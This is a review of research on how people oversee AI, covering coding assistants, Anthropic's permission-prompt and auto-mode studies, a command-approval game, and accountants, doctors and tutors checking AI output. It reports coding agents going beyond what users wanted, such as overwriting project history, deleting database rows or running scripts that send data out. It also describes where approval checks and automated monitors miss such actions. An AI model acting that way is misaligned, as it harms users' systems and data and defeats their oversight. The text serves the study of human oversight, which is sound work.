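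*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 44 professional developers used ready-made security functions for two tasks. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the other without it. The researchers told them in advance that their code would be judged for security, but nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task.

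| Task | Working solutions without Copilot | Working solutions with Copilot | Average time without and with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 26 and 14 min |
| Gmail access | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 62 and 23 min |

Copilot made people faster and helped them get the harder program to work, but it did not significantly improve security. In the connection task, every solution failed to check that the server's certificate belonged to the server it was contacting. People with more programming experience were more likely to produce a working Gmail program, while familiarity with security had no significant effect on that. The study can't be used to rank people by whether they wrote secure code, because everyone failed.

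Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both had rated their security knowledge as high or very high. One asked for a security review, received several useful recommendations and finished without acting on them. The other asked Copilot to double-check its work, and Copilot corrected a setting that would have accepted any certificate, even a forged one. Security knowledge may make people more likely to ask, though this is based on only two people. Participants acknowledged that their code was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments.

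Security experience may also affect how developers treat an AI assistant's code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues studied 47 students and professionals, some of whom used an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. According to Jost and colleagues, those with the assistant wrote less secure code, and participants with security experience were less likely to trust its output and copy it.

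That was a good reason for caution with a model from 2022. But people who distrust an assistant may reject its good suggestions along with its bad ones. If the assistant's advice about a flaw is better than the developer's own judgment, distrust can make the code worse. This might be why people with security experience gained so little from the paid version of Gemini, although nobody has tested that explanation. Assistants have improved a great deal since these studies, so rejecting good advice probably does more harm now.

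### Instructions or credentials?

Telling developers to look for security faults had a far larger effect than any measured difference in their background. A brief instruction raised catch rates by about 40 percentage points in the 2022 review experiment. Five more years of programming experience raised the chance of passing each of Jost and colleagues' checks by 5 to 9 percentage points, and security experience did not raise it. The comparison is rough because developers in the first study reviewed code, while those in the second wrote it.

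Security instructions also work when people have AI to help them. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, asked 80 freelancers to write code that stores passwords. Those who were explicitly asked to store them securely did significantly better, and telling people to use AI did not weaken this effect.

Yet the instruction only helps people use what they already know. Everyone in the studies by Jost and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues knew that security mattered, but most of their code was still insecure. In the review experiments, about half of the developers who were looking for security faults missed the logged password, and most of those who were warned about the unchecked amount still could not find it. Security engineers should have the greatest advantage on faults like these, where attention alone is not enough. None of these studies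 included lay users, but telling them to look for security faults would presumably do little, since they would not recognise MD5 or a missing certificate check as a fault.

If a company already has competent programmers, the results favour telling them what to look for as a first step, before hiring people with security credentials. The case for hiring a specialist is strongest when flaws are unfamiliar or technical, but the direct evidence for this comes from two engineers who tested an experiment.

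It is also unclear how much of this applies to approving an agent's actions. Braz and colleagues used reviewers' comments and checklist answers to judge whether the reviewers had found each flaw, and checked this against what the reviewers said afterwards, so general suspicion would probably not have counted as finding a flaw. But they did not report how many harmless lines reviewers objected to, and an instruction that helps reviewers catch more attacks might also make them block more legitimate work.

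*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examines real reviews of security-related changes that agents proposed on GitHub. It treats the time to a decision and whether developers accepted the change as signs of scrutiny, but neither shows whether the decision was right.

In the experiments, people also read the instruction once, just before a single review. An approval prompt could repeat it every time, but a reviewer who sees it dozens of times a day may stop reading it.

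## Approval prompts tested and recorded at large scale

Participants in most of the experiments so far judged only a few cases, and many knew they should look for faults. People who use agents every day answer far more prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, while trying to get something else done. Anthropic has tested reviewers in conditions closer to everyday use and published records of how customers use Claude Code, its programming agent. A public browser game adds 409,000 decisions. These sources show how much the setting changes what reviewers catch, but they don't directly compare experts with lay users.

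### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

For the experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 people for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the participant approved the command.

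Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The full breakdown follows from the published counts:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little to the check. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

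The announcement calls the testers "paid professional testers", while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers", so it is unclear how much they knew about software. If they were all developers, the 13.6% refusal rate describes people with at least some training in the field. The company did not publish results by experience or occupation, and an average can hide large differences. For example, if a tenth of the testers were security specialists who refused 60% of the dangerous commands, the rest would have refused only 8.4%.

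The testers also worked on an unfamiliar project, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. An engineer responsible for a live database has more reason to read each command and knows better which ones are normal there. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for people protecting their own systems, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, and clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest actions for the check to block. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check did less well on harder cases, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval is roughly 8% to 30%.

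In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows best whether they meant that. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully.

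Employees had refused some of those 52 actions, so people do stop agents in real work. But because the collection was built partly from successful refusals, it cannot show how many other harmful actions employees approved.

### Fewer refusals later in a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Anthropic concludes that people do worse as sessions get longer.

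That is the most likely explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start. The announcement does not explain how the researchers chose when to insert the command, or how many testers saw it late. If no other part of the session had a refusal rate above 17%, the late group can have included at most about 28% of the testers, because a larger group would have brought the overall rate below 13.6%. That is fewer than 300 people, of whom at most about 15 refused.

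People can also refuse fewer dangerous commands without becoming worse at recognising them. Suppose testers early in a session also refused 3% of harmless commands, giving them a d′ of about 0.9. If testers late in a session refused 5% of dangerous commands and 0.5% of harmless ones, they would have the same d′ but a higher threshold for refusing. Without the testers' false-alarm rates, it is unclear whether their threshold rose, their sensitivity fell or both.

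Professionals report a similar change over longer periods. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

### What an approval rate leaves out

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its earlier post put the figure at 93%. The company suspects that many users click through by reflex, and the test results make that plausible. But the approval rate alone is poor evidence of it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if harmful proposals were rare. The share of prompts that people refuse is

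refusal rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

If 0.5% of proposed actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Users who refuse 3% of prompts could be refusing every harmful action and about 2.5% of the harmless ones, or they could be refusing only harmless ones.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If people mostly turn off prompts for routine requests, the remaining prompts are riskier than average, which makes the approval rate more worrying. But the people who still see prompts may be more careful than average.

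Users refuse much more often when the agent presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single actions. That may be true, since users are likely to have opinions about the choices a plan describes. But someone can reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans either.

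Independent records also show that people often correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code, but still accepted insecure code. An automated scan found that those sessions added 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves.

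One reason may be that reviewers are mainly watching for other problems. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is going in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command, though some may rarely see such a command.

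### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data and had been flagged for review by the company's safety system. A language model judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action and rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, would score 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

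Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) summarised this as manual approval being more than twice as likely to result in such harm. That is true of the flagged sessions, but not necessarily of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones, Anthropic's percentages would mean serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones, so auto mode would do slightly worse overall. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions or their share of all sessions.

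The 6.3% also doesn't give a catch rate, because it leaves out the harmful actions that users refused. If 63 harmful actions went ahead, users caught 14% of all harmful actions if they refused 10 others, and 94% if they refused 1,000 others. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that users had already told the agent to run without asking.

Users chose which mode to work in, so the comparison is harder to interpret. People working on production systems may prefer manual approval because their work is risky, and more would then go wrong in their sessions even if they reviewed every action well.

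### New and experienced users

People approve fewer actions individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure exceeds 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from the user's instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

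In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even these users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns.

The move to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If people's habits within each mode had stayed the same, they would have had to interrupt about 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% of other turns to produce these figures. That is a very large difference, though the calculation is rough because it treats shares of sessions as shares of turns. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

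More interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more harm. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The published list of reasons has no separate category for stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done so.

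The most experienced users in these records were also unusually keen. Anthropic included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Less keen users might not have changed their habits in the same way.

Experience with Claude Code is also different from expertise in the work, which Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring. A language model read about 400,000 sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. Evidence such as passing tests confirmed success in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher.

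These figures show who gets work done with an agent, but not who refuses its harmful actions. Experts may have more to check, because each of their instructions led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices. Anthropic can rate users' expertise and record their answers to approval prompts, but neither study breaks down refusals by expertise.

Wu and colleagues surveyed professional developers about approving seven types of agent action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet. Of the developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who review code carefully and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

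Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). Those working on safety-critical systems also did so more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The link with knowing about incidents remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

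Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were an exception and less often approved four of the more sensitive types of action without checking them. These answers are all self-reported, and a developer who approves commands without reading them may be working in an isolated environment where the commands can do little damage.

### A browser game with many threats

In the game that accompanies scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, players have one minute to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands, knowing that some are dangerous. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players made about ten decisions per play, or one every six seconds. About 34% of the commands were threats.

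| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Openly destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data to outsiders or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project, for example to read stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but a typical play contained only three or four threats. In just 20.8% of plays, they caught every threat and refused no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. In 7% of plays, they approved every command.

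In three of the threats, the agent asked to run one of the project's own scripts, which had an ordinary name but malicious contents. Players missed these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code. The one they missed most often, at 64.7%, appeared to run a routine analysis of the program, but the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script also sent data to an outside server.

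These percentages are precise for this game because they come from 9,482 decisions about the three scripts. But three scripts are a small sample of the familiar commands an attacker could use, and the miss rates for the other two scripts were lower, at 48.0% and 44.9%.

Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 59% of requests to download software packages from an internal source, 45% of requests to delete old build files and 43% of requests to stop a program occupying a network port. scalex.dev singles these out as commands that players routinely blocked, and does not give a false-alarm rate for the whole game.

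Players caught 88.3% of the destructive commands (a miss rate of 11.7%) but also refused 45% of the harmless deletions. They could tell the two apart to some extent (d′ of about 1.3), but part of their success came from being suspicious of anything that deletes files.

One command, which 45.9% of players approved, displayed a personal settings file. Some developers keep passwords in that file, so whether the command is dangerous depends on the machine. General security training would not tell a player whether this file contained passwords.

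Misses became less common after the first few commands, then more common again towards the end of a play. Fatigue could explain the later rise, but scalex.dev acknowledges that players may have rushed as the clock ran out. Anthropic's figures, which cover sessions of 50 or more prompts, are better evidence that repetition makes people less likely to refuse.

The statistics count each play separately, so they may include repeat attempts by players who improved with practice. A few players faked their scores, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. The game attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, but its statistics don't include players' occupations.

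### Why players caught more than paid testers

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, while the game's players missed 11.7% of openly destructive ones. The commands were different, but the setting probably explains more of such a large gap than the commands do.

Players knew that their only task was to find threats. The testers were busy with a coding project, and nobody had told them that their approvals mattered. The code-review experiments by Braz and colleagues showed that a warning alone can have a very large effect.

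Threats were also common in the game. When about a third of commands are dangerous, refusing is often right, and players who approve a threat soon learn to be more suspicious. Each tester, by contrast, met only one dangerous command after a series of harmless ones, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. The players had only about six seconds per decision, which should have made them do worse, but the warning and the frequent threats seem to have more than made up for the time pressure.

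The players may have been no better than the testers at recognising danger. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.3 who refuses 45% of harmless commands would catch about 88% of dangerous ones. If the same reviewer became more trusting and refused only 0.8% of harmless commands, they would catch about 14%, almost exactly the testers' result. A different threshold for refusing could therefore explain the whole gap, though this calculation doesn't prove that it did. Daily work resembles Anthropic's test more than the game, because people rarely know in advance that an agent is about to do something dangerous.

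### Familiar names and expert reviewers

The game's results fit the idea that people judge commands by recognising familiar patterns, so that a destructive command alarms them but a malicious script with an ordinary name seems routine. Professionals also seem to watch mainly for visible danger. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A request to run a familiar script might not prompt extra care for either reason.

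The game cannot show whether familiar names fool experts more than lay users. Experienced programmers may approve scripts with familiar names out of habit, but they are also more likely to know that a script can contain anything, whatever its name, and they can understand the suspicious line in the log. Lay users lack this habit, but they may approve a script because its name sounds harmless or refuse it because every command looks strange.

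The overall miss rate of 52.5% doesn't show whether programmers or other players were better at catching disguised threats. If each group made half of the decisions, and programmers missed 70% of the threats while the others missed 35%, the average would be 52.5%. It would be the same if the two rates were swapped. Asking players for their occupation at the start of the game would have helped to distinguish these cases.

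## Accountants, doctors and tutors supervising AI

Anthropic's usage records and the browser game cover a very large number of decisions, but they don't show which reviewers were experts. Studies of professionals who work with AI usually record how experienced the participants are, and some compare seniors with juniors or with people outside the profession. Most of these studies test advice, such as a suggested diagnosis, which the professional can follow or ignore. Accepting a proposed accounting entry is closer to approving an agent's action, because it changes a company's books.

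### Bookkeeping with confidence scores

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. They also surveyed 277 accountants, of whom about 10% used AI in their daily routines, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The software proposes a category for each transaction, with a confidence score for that category.

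When the AI's confidence scores were low, experienced accountants intervened more often than junior ones. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that junior staff were more likely to accept an entry even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, say more cautiously that less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low" or may make too little use of its suggestions. None of the three accounts gives the size of the difference.

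MIT Sloan suggests, only as a possibility, that experienced accountants may have gained more because they were better at reading the scores. It also says that accountants generally still followed the AI's suggestion on uncertain transactions. Experienced accountants may therefore have intervened more often than juniors but still accepted many doubtful entries.

A confidence score could help an accountant catch a mistake. Suppose a company pays a restaurant $1,200 in December, and the software files the payment under staff meals with 55% confidence. The money actually bought gift cards that the company gave its employees as bonuses. An experienced accountant sees the low score, finds such a round restaurant bill odd just before the holidays, and asks for the receipt. A junior accountant accepts the category because restaurants sell meals. If the score had been 95%, the experienced accountant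 might well have accepted it too.

Suppose the software processes 1,000 transactions. It gives 100 of them low scores, and 30 of those are wrong. Of the 900 with high scores, 18 are wrong. The experienced accountant checks 80 of the low-scoring entries and corrects 21 of the 24 errors in them. The junior checks 40 and corrects 9 of the 12 errors in them. If neither looks at the high-scoring entries, the experienced accountant catches 44% of all 48 errors and the junior catches 19%. Even a perfect reviewer who checked only low-scoring entries would catch at most 30 of the 48 (63%).

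Researchers can tell from the software's records that one accountant intervened twice as often as another, but to learn how many errors each caught, they would have to compare the entries with receipts or with an independent expert's answers. An accountant who intervenes more may also replace more correct categories with wrong ones. The measured difference between experienced and less experienced accountants is therefore in their behaviour, and it is only an inference that the experienced ones caught more errors.

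The study's quality measures don't settle this either. Firms using the AI sorted their transactions into 12% more account categories and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. A more detailed ledger is more useful if the details are right, but it gives the software more chances to choose the wrong category.

Experienced accountants also chose different work for the AI. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes Choi and Xie's finding that more experienced accountants used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which are amounts a company records before any money changes hands. Accruals take more judgement, so experts may avoid some errors by not delegating them. This makes it harder to compare experts' interventions with juniors', because the two groups may have been reviewing different kinds of entries.

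The firms had chosen to use AI, so they could have differed from other firms in many ways. Choi and Xie planned a supplementary experiment to address this. Their registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), describes assigning accountants by coin toss, 50 to use AI and 50 to work without it. In a pilot, people with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. That result supports giving accountants the software, but it doesn't compare experienced accountants with juniors.

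### Finance managers and auditors

In a larger experiment, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and counted how many of the errors managers found. They gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Finance managers checked budgets, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and others that a human employee had.

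In the AI tool group, managers who submitted their reviews caught 41% of the errors on average, and about 30% of the items they flagged were not errors. The remaining 12% of the group submitted nothing. These managers review documents as part of their jobs, so professional experience did not guarantee a high catch rate, at least with about four minutes per document.

Wiles and colleagues also tested whether managers knew how well they had done. Each manager could ask for a second reviewer. Managers who had caught fewer than half the errors earned reward tickets for asking, while those who had caught more than half lost tickets if they asked. In the AI tool group, 46% asked, and 58% of managers made the choice that fitted their performance. Because the average catch rate was below half, asking every time would probably have worked at least as well.

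The name given to the drafter made no difference on average, but it did matter among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers caught 37% of the errors when they thought a tool had drafted the documents. When they thought an AI employee had, they caught about 7 percentage points fewer but asked for a second review more often, which partly made up for their weaker checking. These figures come from the March draft of the paper. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a version with a new subtitle appeared in July 2026.

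The sample ranged from middle managers to executives, but the March draft doesn't show whether seniority helps, because it breaks the results down by firm size, industry and use of AI, not by rank or years of experience.

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest before working on an audit case that included good advice based largely on an AI system. Those who had written about their weakest skill were more likely to discount the advice severely.

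The researchers think that auditors who feel weak at AI become defensive when their firms emphasize it so much. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute, and the results suggested that many auditors may feel defensive without any prompting. Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, also points out that auditors learn to look for problems in everything.

The advice in these experiments was good, so the results cannot show whether writing about a strength improved the auditors' judgement or just made them more willing to accept any advice, including bad advice. The most direct test of what Choi and Xie's records suggest would be to compare how well junior and senior auditors catch errors planted in an AI system's work. Neither these experiments nor the one by Wiles and colleagues did this.

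### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI system that doctors have reason to trust stops working properly. They had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but set its suggestions so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and none in the last ten. In those last ten cases, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which was a further sign that something was wrong.

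Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants who first classified the sounds without help did about equally well throughout, so the cases had not become harder. From the second block on, people were less accurate with the AI than without it.

Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong and each case had only two possible answers, so participants' 58% accuracy is also the rate at which they caught the AI's errors. In the other 42% of cases, they gave the same wrong answer as the AI, although they would have got some of those wrong on their own.

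Participants had the opposite problem in the first block, where they rejected correct suggestions. Nine of the ten suggestions were right, so accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 90%, but participants reached only 81%. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct suggestions, depending on how often they caught the wrong one.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned its declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. A reviewer can reject individual suggestions without noticing the decline, but then has no reason to switch the system off or report it.

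Schlicker and colleagues expected people to do better if they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Half of the participants answered first and could then revise. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's suggestion first. There is no sign that judging first helped, but it may not have done any harm either, since the 95% interval for the 13-point gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about −2 to 27 points.

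One reason, the researchers tentatively suggest, is that participants may have doubted themselves more than the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers during the experiment, although those answers did not become less accurate. When a system with a reported accuracy of 96% keeps giving different answers from yours, it's reasonable to wonder whether you are the one making the mistakes.

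Experience made no detectable difference, and the conclusions stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for work experience or self-rated skill at listening to hearts. But the 48 "physicians" included 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and only 11 more experienced doctors. Those 11 came from various specialties, so even a fairly large advantage for specialists could have gone undetected.

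### Experience among radiologists

In studies of their own daily work, more experienced radiologists have been better at resisting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

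*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller test with nine readers. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in a blood vessel. The researchers recorded how often readers still rated those scans as completely unremarkable.

| Measure | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
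|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly with correct advice | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly with wrong advice | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans rated unremarkable with a false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The three groups in each study did about equally well when nothing misled them. An employer who tested these radiologists only with a reliable AI system would have seen almost no benefit from experience. Experience helped when the AI was wrong, which is also when a reviewer is most useful.

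The very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. In the aneurysm study, false findings had no overall effect on the most experienced readers, but that group apparently included only three readers. Both studies presented wrong advice far more often than a good product would.

Experience could have mattered more here than in the heart-sound study because the task was closer to the participants' everyday work. Even a senior anaesthetist may be out of practice at recognising a heart murmur.

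Less experienced readers may also let the AI determine their confidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. This improves calibration if the AI is right, but makes a trainee more confident in a wrong assessment if the AI is mistaken.

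Senior doctors' reluctance to change their judgments protects them from an AI's false findings, but it can also stop them from correcting their own mistakes. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system correctly identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve. Before seeing its output, cardiologists had misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases, which the researchers had selected to include difficult ones. The cardiologists, particularly the most experienced, changed their reporting habits little after receiving the AI's help.

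### Tutors who reject good advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake in 47 trained tutors and 48 people without professional training, who judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Good praise credits effort and names something specific that the student did, so "Good job" is too vague. Everybody studied guidelines and examples first. An AI system then labelled each instance of praise as effective or ineffective, and the researchers arranged for 80% of its labels to be right.

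The figures below are for the version in which people saw only the AI's label, without an explanation. The rejection rates are calculated from the published error rates.

| Measure | Tutors | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Correct labels rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Average time with the AI's label | 5.9 s | 6.9 s |

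Tutors rejected significantly more of the wrong labels, but also significantly more of the correct ones. Both groups had a d′ of about 0.4, so the tutors were no better at telling good advice from bad and did not show the benefit of expertise that radiologists showed. They had a lower threshold for rejecting advice (c of about 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the others).

Since most of the labels were right, the more trusting group was slightly more accurate. If both groups' rejection rates stayed the same, tutors would be more accurate once the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. Tutors would also be preferable at the experiment's 20% error rate if missing an error were more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct label.

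The tutors were experts only in a loose sense. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they judged praise no better than the other participants. The experiment is better evidence about people who see themselves as professionals but have no measured advantage at the task. Such people may override AI advice because they feel qualified to, and a company that selects reviewers by job title could easily select some of them.

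Explanations did not help people choose which advice to follow. When the AI explained its labels in writing, people accepted more of the correct ones but also more of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and decisions took about 10 to 12 seconds instead of 6 or 7.

More experienced teachers can also leave an AI system's mistakes partly uncorrected. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the right grade, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers attributed the grade either to a colleague or to an AI system.

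When the student deserved an 8, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an AI system. The difference was 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. When the student deserved a 2, the source of the grade made no clear difference. The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience, but the teachers averaged about 20 years of experience and the study included no laypeople.

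The error was easy to see, so these teachers knew enough to correct it. Those who left an unfairly low grade in place tended to see the AI as more competent, which suggests that they took its strictness as a sign of competence. Accountants and security engineers might similarly be slow to question an agent that seems cautious, such as one that proposes deleting old customer records to protect privacy.

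### Feedback, visible uncertainty and time

Differences between the professions could explain why experience helps in some studies and not in others. The feedback column below describes the nature of the work, which none of these studies measured.

| Profession | Feedback in daily work | Uncertainty shown in the study | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Some errors surface when accounts don't match or a client complains | A score for each transaction | Unknown for transactions; about 4 minutes per document for the managers |
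| Doctors judging heart sounds | A heart scan can settle the question | Only the overall accuracy of 96% | No set limit |
| Radiologists | Biopsies and later cancers, sometimes after years | A suggested rating or a marked finding | 13 to 21 seconds in a separate study |
| Tutors | Little, since one remark rarely has a visible effect | A label, sometimes with reasons | 6 to 12 seconds |

If good intuition requires feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argue, accountants and radiologists should benefit more from experience than tutors do. The results fit that prediction but support it only weakly, because the tutors were also much younger and less experienced. Experience did not protect the teachers in Greece, who had plenty of it.

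The accounting software was the only system here that showed reviewers which of its suggestions to doubt. Participants in the heart-sound study knew only the system's high average accuracy, which didn't help them judge individual cases and became badly misleading as the system failed. Confidence scores might have helped, but only if they had fallen along with the system's accuracy, and a faulty system can produce scores as high as a working one's.

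The usefulness of confidence scores also depends on what reviewers do with the time they save. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists spent 21 seconds on a mammogram without AI and 13 seconds with it. They raised fewer false alarms with AI, but their sensitivity to cancer fell by 7%. Scores can improve an accountant's work if the accountant skips every high-scoring entry and spends the time saved on the doubtful ones. If the accountant finishes earlier instead, nobody looks for the errors that remain in the high-scoring entries.

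### From judging advice to approving an action

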